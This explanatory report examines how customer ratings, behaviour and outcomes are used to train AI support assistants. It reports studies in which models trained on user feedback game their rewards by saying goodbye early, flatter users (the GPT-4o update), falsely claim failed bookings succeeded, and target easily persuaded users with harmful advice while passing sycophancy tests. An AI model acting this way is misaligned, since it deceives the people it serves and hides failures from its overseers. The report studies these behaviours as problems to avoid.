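Customers are the best source on whether a refund arrived, but most of the feedback they give during a chat is about something else, such as whether they liked the reply. Workers learn that a refund never came only if the customer writes back, so they can't tell whether a silent customer got the money or gave up on it.

Customer feedback takes three forms. Explicit ratings are those that customers choose to give, such as stars, a thumbs-up or a heart. Behaviour within the conversation includes thanking the assistant, rephrasing a question, asking to speak to a person or leaving. Outcomes come later, such as whether the case stays closed, the refund arrives or the customer disputes the charge with their bank.

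One chat can produce a rating, a reaction during the conversation and a later outcome, and these can disagree. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a refund within three days. The customer gives it five stars, says thanks and leaves, then writes again on the fourth day. Only the outcome reveals the false promise, but it arrives days later, and in another case the bank might be to blame for a late refund.

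The same behaviour also means different things in different products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Someone who writes to one of these characters again within ten minutes is probably enjoying the conversation, while a hotel guest who writes again that soon probably didn't get an answer.

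### Who bothers to rate

Most customers never give an explicit rating. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) reports early feedback on an assistant that Adobe built for one of its business data platforms. Across ten client organisations, about 11% of interactions received a positive rating, 13% a negative one and 76% none. Users at two of the organisations never rated anything, and one person gave about 30% of all the feedback.

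The customers who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 guests use the hotel assistant and 800 are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied guests and 30% of the other 200 leave a rating, the centre receives 40 good ratings and 60 bad ones. Most of the ratings are then bad, even though four in five guests were satisfied.

That distortion would still leave better replies with better scores. Training suffers more when customers rate some kinds of reply and not others. Guests who receive a goodwill credit (reply A) may gladly give five stars, and guests who receive a refusal (B) may rate it to complain. Guests the assistant hands to a worker (C) may never see the rating screen, or may rate the worker instead.

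Customers can also approve of a wrong answer because it looks right. An early version of Adobe's assistant had an error rate above 50%, but its users did not seem to notice how high it was. In response, Maharaj and colleagues sorted errors by their effect on the user and put convincing wrong answers in the most serious category. They relied mainly on trained human evaluators to find them.

### Training on hearts at Meta

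In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general chatbot on its users' heart-shaped "Love" reactions. They argued that paid raters who follow a developer's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly associated with new users still being active in their second week.

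Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The team assembled a dataset of a million examples, raised the share with hearts in it to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version.

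The team then used predicted hearts as one of three rewards in training. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from annotators' judgments. Meta trained three versions, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. It tested each version on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
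| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Over the same number of messages, about 2,000 more replies contained the word "bye". Users often give a heart as they leave, so training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". It answered one user's gibberish with a string of farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

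The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The reward model for hearts also tended to give lower scores to proper refusals, since people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of its training data, but this helped little, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The hotel centre would also need a separate reward for following the refund policy, or guests' ratings would push the assistant away from B even when B was correct.

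Han and colleagues also found that the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and thought it was likely to be useful only for tone. The moderate version shows that a small weight can help with tone without obvious reward hacking, but its 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%.

Meta's product was a consumer chatbot, and users' heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Few guests will send a heart to an assistant that handles refunds. The early goodbyes are more likely to recur in customer support, because an assistant that says goodbye too soon may also close more chats.

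Nie and colleagues found further problems when they tried to predict Meta users' reactions. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the model trained to predict their reactions scored long answers above questions. Its predictions also reflected the mood of earlier messages rather than the latest reply. Another of the team's reward models, trained on user conversations, rated one new version's replies as better 70.7% of the time, but in live use that version reduced the depth of users' engagement by 2.9%. The team decided not to use predicted reactions as a direct reward and used them only to help choose among candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning, where one odd prediction can do less damage.

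### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A sycophantic hotel assistant might agree with an angry guest that a booking was refundable when it wasn't.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

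The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies. Because the changes were made together, it is impossible to tell from this account how much the ratings contributed.

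OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released it. The live comparison was a weak check for sycophancy because it measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged.

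Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block releases over behaviour problems even when live comparisons look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The hotel centre can't run tests on OpenAI's scale, but before each release someone can read 50 chats in which the guest was wrong and check that the assistant still told them so.

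Training a model for a pleasant tone may make it less accurate even if nobody rewards agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to be warmer raised their error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions. The increase was about 11 points when users stated a false belief.

### Learning which users to deceive

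Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a model might go to win good ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same kind of model. Their training method uses ratings of single replies and needs no preference pairs, which suits customer feedback because a customer normally sees only one reply.

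In one of the study's four settings, the model helped people book trips, but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give the model a bad rating for mentioning it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of going.

In another setting, users described personal problems, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage their plans while still giving other users appropriate advice. It identified them from cues in their background, such as signs that they were easily convinced. After this training, the model scored no differently than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

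The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Harmful advice remained common even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. For the booking assistant, they had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. The assistant no longer learned to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

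This is an early result from small models. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to target a minority of users, but they do not show how often feedback from real customers would lead to this.

Later work suggests that honest customers may suffer too. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained another small model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model couldn't see which users these were. Zhang and colleagues varied their share from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault.

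Before training, the model sided with about 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten points added to the share of validation-seekers, and stayed level when there were none. The model still distinguished between the two groups of posters, but it sided with both more often. Asking for an honest answer made little difference. Among posters at fault, the model's support rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request. When users stated their wish during training, the model mostly singled out those users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Standard sycophancy tests missed the change here as well.

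Either pattern could appear in refund chats. When a guest demands agreement, the assistant can learn to exploit that cue. If other guests want agreement but don't show it, the assistant may give a falsely comforting answer to someone who only asks whether the deadline has passed. Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users, but the Meta and OpenAI cases suggest that real ratings can produce milder versions of the problem. The hotel centre should therefore report separately how often the assistant agrees with guests who are right and with guests who are wrong.

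### When a closed case counts as success

A deployer can avoid ratings by fine-tuning the assistant on chats that ended in a resolution, or by using a reward of 1 for a case that closes and 0 for one that doesn't. This costs little, covers every chat and seems close to what the customer wanted.

The software company Intercom sells Fin, an automated system that answers support questions for other businesses, and has trained its own models for it, called Apex. In *Announcing Fin Apex*, Intercom claims that one large gaming business's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight after the switch to Apex. On Fin's product page, Intercom claims that the second version of Apex has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements).

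Doyle (2025), in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, says the training data come from logs of real Fin conversations, with identifying details removed. VentureBeat reports that Intercom started from an open-weight model it declined to name. Intercom describes its data and results in these statements but not the reward it used, so the statements are better evidence for training on support conversations than for using resolution as the reward.

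Intercom counts two kinds of resolution and charges businesses $0.99 for either. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more. Intercom acknowledges that a frustrated customer who leaves can be counted as an assumed resolution, although its chatbot, Fin, is supposed to hand the chat to a person if it detects frustration. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. That rule would not apply to a hotel guest who instead rings the hotel or complains to their bank.

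Suppose the hotel centre trains its model with a reward of 1 whenever a guest asks for nothing more. The vague reply "The hotel will be in touch" ends 85% of chats, but only 30% of guests get their problem solved. Clear instructions for claiming a refund solve the problem for 55% of guests but end only 60% of chats, because many guests then ask about the form. The average reward is 0.85 for the vague reply and 0.60 for the clear one, so training favours the vague reply even though it helps fewer guests.

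Resolution rates can also rise without any improvement in the answers. On the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom's AI chief, Fergal Reid, said that slower replies raise these rates. A delay can't make a reply more accurate if its text is the same.

A case that stays open isn't always a failure either. A guest may send three angry messages after the assistant correctly refuses a request, and a reward for closing the case would then penalise that refusal. Intercom does not charge businesses when a customer asks for a person, which is fair to them. But if the hotel centre used the same rule as a training reward, the assistant would get no reward for a necessary handover.

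Confirmed resolutions are the safer measure because the guest has at least said something positive, but they come too early to catch a false promise. The centre could wait two weeks, link contacts by chat, phone and email, and count a refund as successful only once the payment has gone through. That would be slower and require data from other systems, but those data would also show which reassuring replies had been untrue.

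### Bias against the person serving

A worker's race and gender can affect how customers rate them. Hekman, Aquino and colleagues (2010), in *An Examination of Whether and How Racial and Gender Biases Influence Customer Satisfaction*, showed people videos of a shop worker serving a customer. Every video used the same script, but the worker was a white man, a white woman or a Black man. Viewers were more satisfied with the white man's service. The researchers also found signs of bias in patients' ratings of doctors. They argued that customer ratings are especially open to bias because the raters are anonymous and untrained and have no clear standard to apply.

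Later work suggests that the rating scale affects racial bias in customer ratings. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, studied an online platform for home repairs. Customers gave non-white workers slightly lower ratings on a five-star scale, and the gap disappeared when the platform switched to thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A mildly prejudiced customer can take off one star but may be unwilling to give good work a thumbs-down.

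These studies are about ratings of people, so their findings apply most directly to old chats in which guests could see a worker's name or photograph. If the hotel centre trains only on its top-rated chats, it may leave out good replies from workers whom guests marked down unfairly. Deleting the names before training wouldn't correct the scores, so the assistant could still learn to avoid phrases those workers often use.

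The centre could have other guests rate a sample of the same replies without names and compare the results with the original scores. The risk should be smaller for drafts that guests know a machine wrote, but some may remain if the assistant has a human name or voice. The centre can test this by assigning names at random and checking whether identical replies get different ratings.

### What only the customer can report

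Despite these problems, the case for asking customers is strong. A manager can confirm that a reply followed the policy, and a worker can confirm that it matched the booking record, but neither can tell whether a guest who doesn't write back understood it, got the money or had to spend an hour on the phone. The result also affects customers directly, while the centre may save money when a guest gives up.

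Most of the failures described above came from using customers' reactions as a reward, but the same reactions can be valuable for finding problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A reviewer who reads those chats can work out what it was. A guest may have disliked a correct refusal, or the assistant may have given the wrong deadline, and only the wrong deadline calls for a change in the assistant.

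The hotel centre should ask guests directly whether their problems were solved, and should wait long enough for them to know. Ten days after a refund chat, it could write to a random sample of guests, including those who gave no feedback at the time, and offer a small payment for answering questions such as "Has the refund reached you?" and "Did you have to contact anyone else?" These questions ask about events, so a guest's opinion of the assistant's manner should affect the answers less than it affects a star rating.

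Even a few hundred answers would be enough to check the signals that are easier to collect. If 40 out of 100 guests who left silently say they still have the problem, the centre should stop counting silence as success. It could also compare the results for different replies. The answers would not show whether a guest was entitled to a refund, since someone who was correctly refused will also say they received no money. The centre could ask those guests whether they understood the reason and knew what else they could try.

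## When the groups judge the same work

A guest who was refused a refund and a reviewer who thinks the refusal was correct can judge the same chat differently and both be right. To find out why groups disagree, a deployer needs their judgments of the same work, but few published studies provide them. T-Tech's study comes closest in customer support. In medicine, several teams have asked clinicians and patients to rate the same replies.

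### Why a correct reply can be a bad example

T-Tech's assistant answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. It looks up rules and customer records, then either answers, asks a question, hands the chat to a worker or sends the customer to another part of the support system.

Stoianov and colleagues could verify 74.8% of the factual claims in workers' past replies using only the information available to the assistant. About half of the other claims depended on customer records that the assistant didn't have or had only in part. The rest relied on rules missing from its documents, or on practical knowledge, such as whether the company ever reconsiders a decision. The developers read a sample and thought workers had made a mistake in at most about 5% of cases.

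Even a correct reply can therefore teach the assistant to state a payment date it hasn't looked up. Deleting the date doesn't fix the example, because the reply then doesn't answer the customer's question about when the money would arrive. This probably explains much of why the assistant met only 55.2% of customers' needs in tests after training on rewritten replies, compared with 80.4% after training on a larger model's examples. The larger model had worked with the assistant's own tools, so its examples show what to do when a record is missing, such as looking elsewhere or handing the chat over. The rewriting changed only the final wording. The gap is therefore better evidence that workers' replies don't suit an assistant with access to less information than they have, and only weak evidence about how well workers serve customers.

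The workers' replies were still useful. T-Tech used the unverified claims as a list of gaps to fill, and editors added facts such as how long a customer's status takes to update (up to 96 hours). The assistant was rewarded for including the verified claims in its answers. When an early version of this reward counted every claim in a worker's reply, 39.1% of the resulting model's answers were flagged for unsupported or rule-breaking statements. Counting only verified claims cut that to 32.5%, but the share of answers that met the customer's need also fell, from 72.6% to 68.3%. Customers probably wanted some of the facts that the assistant couldn't check.

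### What the quality reviewers changed

T-Tech's developers turned the quality reviewers' comments on 674 answers into 14 checks, leaving out matters of taste such as how to greet a customer. They then applied the checks to workers' replies in the same conversations. They kept only the ten checks that the assistant failed in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than the workers did.

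Workers' habits therefore helped determine which of the reviewers' complaints would count. That makes sense if the aim is for the assistant to match the workers' standard, but it misses any fault the assistant and workers share. If neither the hotel centre's workers nor its assistant tell guests how to appeal against a refusal, the rule would drop that check even if a reviewer objected every time.

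The most serious failures, such as revealing another person's bonus, had a weight of 0.5. Leaving aside the separate penalty for missing the customer's need, the share of the reward that a reply kept was:

0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − total weight of the failed checks)

The total could not exceed 1. One serious failure therefore reduced a reply's reward by 30%, and no combination of failures could reduce it by more than 60%.

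These penalties replaced a general score for following the rules. With them, flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the assistant met customers' needs ten percentage points more often. It also answered in 89.3% of cases, up from 78.2%, so it wasn't avoiding errors by answering less often. But the developers introduced the ten checks and the penalty for missing the customer's need together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reviewers' comments.

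The reviewers had faults of their own. Stoianov and colleagues compared human reviewers' labels for 1,025 answers with the verdicts of an automated judge. The reviewers could see full customer records, while the judge saw only the evidence available to the assistant. They disagreed about 291 answers, and the team read all of them:

| What the team found | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge had missed a real error | 103 |
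| The reviewers' screen had garbled a currency symbol, and they had marked it as an error | 70 |
| The answer contained an unsupported addition that the reviewers considered harmless | 67 |
| The reviewers had missed an omission | 40 |
| Other reasons | 11 |

Nearly a quarter of the disagreements came from a display fault that affected the pound sign. A deployer that had treated them as differences in standards might have held several meetings about them.

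### What customers did next

The developers trained one version of the assistant to match workers' answer templates. They sorted conversations into 15 common situations, each with its own template, and rewarded the assistant for matching the template's order, detail and tone. Judged on how well it matched the templates, this version beat the one T-Tech eventually deployed in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner.

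In a live trial, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the other version. It cut the time workers spent per customer by 11.0%, compared with 28.6% for the other version. Reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations and 0.9% of the other version's.

The trial shows that resembling a good worker's reply was a poor guide to whether the assistant could finish the conversation. It doesn't show that customers disliked the workers' style, because the two versions differed in other ways too. The template version had not been trained with the reviewers' ten checks. In earlier tests it had also given a written answer less often (78.2% of cases, against 88.9% for the other version), and a chat that the assistant hands to a worker can't count as one the assistant closed itself.

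T-Tech then tested the chosen version for eight days against its old rule-based chatbot, with about 17,500 conversations for each.

| Measure | Source | Old chatbot | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | Chat records | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer returned within 24 hours | Customers' behaviour | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Customer returned within 48 hours | Customers' behaviour | 34.1% | 28.9% |
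| Customer returned within five days | Customers' behaviour | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| At least one error in the consultation | Quality reviewers | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average satisfaction score | Customers' ratings | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | Customers' ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |

The fall in repeat contact makes it less likely that the assistant closed more chats simply by ending them before solving the customer's problem. But the gap shrank from 5.2 percentage points after two days to 2.9 after five, so some customers may just have come back later. Customers who gave up, or who wrote again about something else, would also affect these figures.

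The reviewers saw a large improvement, while the customers' ratings were slightly worse, though not by a statistically significant amount. The biggest improvement the reviewers recorded was a fall in actions unrelated to what the customer needed, from 17.1% of interactions to 1.5%. Both groups' judgments may be accurate, because a customer who learns promptly and correctly that no bonus is due may still give a bad rating. Only about one conversation in ten received a rating, so the customers who gave one may not have been typical.

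All these comparisons are with an old chatbot, so they don't show whether customers would have preferred a worker. They also test the whole system, including better documents and tools, and can't isolate how much each group's judgments contributed.

### Drafts that patients like and clinicians leave unused

Many American hospitals let patients send written questions to their clinicians, and some now use language models to draft the replies. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' replies to 59 such messages with AI-written ones. Thirty lay readers gave the AI replies an average of 3.96 out of 5 for satisfaction and the clinicians' replies 3.05.

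The AI replies were nearly six times as long as the clinicians', averaging 1,471 characters against 254. Longer clinician replies tended to score higher, but length made no clear difference among the AI replies. This may mean that very short answers disappointed readers, but that extra length didn't help once an answer was long enough.

Clinicians who receive AI-drafted replies in their daily work use few of them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by Garcia and colleagues in which 162 clinicians and other staff used an average of 20% of the drafts. Usage was 12% in a second pilot. In a third, it rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined, but only 2.6% of the drafts were sent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues,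 2026) covers 366 studies of patient messaging, including 35 on AI-drafted replies. It also found low use of drafts in live pilots and a near-universal need for editing.

Patients and clinicians had different tasks in these studies, so the results don't show that patients like AI replies and clinicians don't. In Kim's study, lay readers rated their satisfaction, while clinicians rated the quality of the information and the empathy. The clinicians in the pilots were deciding whether to send a draft to a real patient. They complained about tone, relevance and accuracy, but a busy doctor might also ignore a good draft because typing "Yes, that's fine" is quicker than checking 1,400 characters. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying.

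Patients' ratings also depend on who they think wrote the reply. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a health system's patient advisory committee for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). Each member read replies to imaginary messages, with a label naming a human or AI author or no label. Some labels were deliberately false. Members preferred the AI-written replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but replies labelled as AI-written scored 0.13 points lower than those labelled as human-written, whoever had written them.

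The labels had a small effect, and more than three-quarters of responses were positive in every condition. Still, the hotel centre shouldn't combine guests' ratings of assistant chats with their ratings of drafts sent under a worker's name as if they measured the same thing.

These studies used models from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Their findings about what each group notices may last longer, because patients still can't see what a specialist sees in a reply.

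### The same question for doctors and patients

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions that patients had asked on a German website and compared the answers from the site's doctors with ChatGPT's. Sixty-four patients and 15 specialists both rated how empathetic each answer was and whether it would have helped them, without knowing who had written it.

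Patients and specialists both preferred ChatGPT's answers to the doctors'. Patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.04 for usefulness, compared with 2.98 for the doctors'. But at least one specialist thought that 16 of ChatGPT's answers might cause harm. Specialists rated those answers less useful than ChatGPT's others (3.93 against 4.59), but patients did not. To spot one of the risks, a reader had to know that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

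For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists in the relevant field objected, so the specialists did not agree about the danger either. They also rated harm and usefulness at the same time, and someone who has just called an answer harmful is unlikely to call it useful. Even so, patients' ratings gave no indication of which answers worried a specialist.

Doctors and patients can also give opposite answers to the same question. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's replies with those of 17 Chinese oncologists in 4,257 consultations. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated the empathy of the replies on the same five-point scale. The table shows the percentage of replies each group put in the top two categories.

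| Type of consultation | Who wrote the reply | Oncologists' ratings | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Doctor | 6.4% | 61.6% |
| | GPT-4 | 76.2% | 56.8% |
| Deciding on treatment | Doctor | 30.2% | 70.3% |
| | GPT-4 | 47.2% | 16.9% |

Training on the oncologists' ratings would have rewarded GPT-4's manner in both kinds of consultation. The patients' ratings would have favoured the doctors, strongly for treatment decisions. Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's words of comfort and lifestyle advice looked empathetic to oncologists, while patients struggled to find the information they needed. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Many of the doctors also already knew the patients they were answering, but GPT-4 did not.

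Smaller studies suggest the pattern isn't stable. For *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues had three doctors and three patients rate answers to 263 questions about bowel disease. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete than those in a guide written mostly by specialists. The doctors rated the guide as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT higher on accuracy. The patients also found the guide more empathetic, but the doctors saw no difference. With three people in each group, one person's tastes could explain much of these results. The guide did clearly better than ChatGPT on a set of 20 questions that patients had helped to answer.

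In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, clinicians and researchers rated charities' materials on strokes as more empathetic than AI answers, while stroke survivors rated the two about equally. The difference went the other way in Bai's study, where oncologists were more impressed by the AI's empathy than patients were. Because the direction varies, a deployer can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed amount to one group's scores.

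An overall average isn't reliable either. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found that AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy than doctors' replies. The effect is large, but the reviewed studies used different kinds of raters and the results varied considerably. In Bai's data, the choice of raters would determine which side won.

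### Teachers' scores and students' likes

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in education, covering AI comments on more than 20,000 essay drafts by students of English. Teachers scored the comments against set criteria, and students could like or dislike them. On average, both groups approved. Teachers' mean scores were between 4 and 5, and students gave more likes than dislikes. But the paper reports no significant overlap between the two measures for individual comments.

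The essay study suggests that even if managers and guests both approved of the hotel centre's assistant on average, their ratings would not be interchangeable as training data. Training depends on which particular replies score well, so a model trained on the students' likes could learn to write quite different comments from one trained on the teachers' scores.

The students gave few likes, and most came from the more engaged students, which would weaken any relationship between likes and the teachers' scores. The teachers often disagreed among themselves, and when the researchers reviewed some of those cases, each teacher stood by their score and gave a reason. Once again, the groups had answered different questions, since a student may like a comment because it is easy to act on and a teacher may value one because it is correct.

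### Information, interests or the question

The best-documented differences between the groups are differences in information. T-Tech's workers could see records that its assistant could not, and specialists noticed medical risks that patients could not recognise. More ratings from patients would not have revealed those risks. The useful response is to give raters the missing information or to ask someone who already has it. Cavalier's labels are a milder case, because the words stayed the same and only the readers' beliefs about the author changed.

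Differences in what each group was asked probably explain much of the contrast between satisfied lay readers and clinicians who ignore drafts, and between teachers' scores and students' likes. When Armbruster and colleagues asked doctors and patients the same questions, both groups preferred the same source overall. But people can interpret the same question differently. An oncologist asked about empathy may judge whether a reply contains words that ought to comfort a patient, while a patient judges whether it is comforting. This could explain Bai's results, though other explanations would fit too.

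There is much less evidence about interests, mainly because most of these raters had little at stake. Kim's lay readers had not sent the messages, and Armbruster's specialists did not have to treat anyone who followed the advice. The clinicians in the pilots did have an interest in saving time, but nobody separated that interest from their doubts about the drafts. T-Tech's interests are clearest in its stated aim to close more conversations without a human while keeping critical errors below 5%, a target that did not include customer satisfaction. Stoianov and colleagues also did not study the longer-term effects on workload, so the workers, who were the most likely to object to the conversations left over for them, had no chance to do so.

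Suppose the hotel centre's assistant promises a guest that a colleague will ring the hotel by 6 pm. The guest finds the reply reassuring and a manager approves it, but a worker rejects it. If the manager changes their mind after learning that nobody is free before 8 pm, the manager and the worker disagreed because the manager lacked that information. If the guest was rating the tone and the worker was rating whether the call was possible, those two didn't disagree at all. Now suppose the centre finds someone who could stay late to make the call, and asks everyone whether the assistant should make such promises. If the manager still says yes and the worker who would have to stay still says no, their interests differ, and collecting more ratings won't resolve the disagreement.

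## Measuring disagreement and finding its cause

Tracing a disagreement takes time, so a deployer should first ask whether it would affect the model. If an assistant trained on managers' ratings behaved just like one trained on guests' ratings, the hotel centre could collect whichever ratings were cheaper. The closest experiment compared demographic groups instead of jobs, but suggests that the choice of raters changes a model.

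### Training a separate model for each group

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the groups rated replies from the same pool of 1,761 and saw the same definitions. The chatbot had no safety filters, and the researchers told it to write some replies as a believer in patriarchy and others as an empathetic person, so the replies varied widely.

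On average, men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a reply a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of doing so.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven open models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

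In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original replies more harshly produced the model with the better score. Stricter raters may teach a model more, but the scorer was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose standards may happen to be closer to those of the stricter groups. Two human experts agreed with it about 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 replies, too few to settle the question.

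Agreement within each group was low. For the toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on "women's ratings" therefore learned from women who often disagreed with one another.

Raters gave the same reply different ratings in about 85% of cases, so Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling the disagreement. The table shows how much each changed toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the untrained models.

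| Treatment of differing ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Keeping only replies on which all raters agreed did worst, partly because it left far fewer examples. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, but majority voting, which discards minority views, did little better than picking a rater at random. Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per reply, so the number of examples probably doesn't explain the other differences.

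The choice between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote changed toxicity by 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings, and an engineer could make that choice without telling anyone. Five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than the same answers converted to yes or no (0.242 against 0.198). The hotel centre would have to weigh that benefit against the racial bias found in five-star ratings of home repairs.

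These groups were demographic, so the results can't show how much a model trained on managers' ratings would differ from one trained on workers' ratings. That difference might be larger than the differences between demographic groups, because managers and workers see different records and are responsible for different outcomes.

Two older projects had already shown that a single answer can poorly represent a varied set of raters. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared a diverse crowd's safety judgments on 350 chatbot conversations with those of the in-house experts who define the rating guidelines. The expert and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations, with only the expert seeing a problem in 30% and only the crowd in 4%. Careless mistakes would probably not lean so heavily one way, so the experts seem to have applied a stricter standard.

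For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. In the American sample, the most popular model was a person's first choice only 45% of the time, even though each person saw at most four models at once.

### A group is a poor guide to a person

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had made judgments such as how polite an email was or how offensive a comment was. They trained a language model to predict the rating a particular person would give, and varied the information it received about that person. Adding the person's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat. Adding an identifying number, which let the model learn each person's rating habits, improved them much more, and the four attributes then added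 almost nothing.

The attributes barely helped for people whose ratings the model had never seen. Even for familiar raters, the gain came mainly from people whose combination of attributes nobody else shared, so the combination identified them as individuals.

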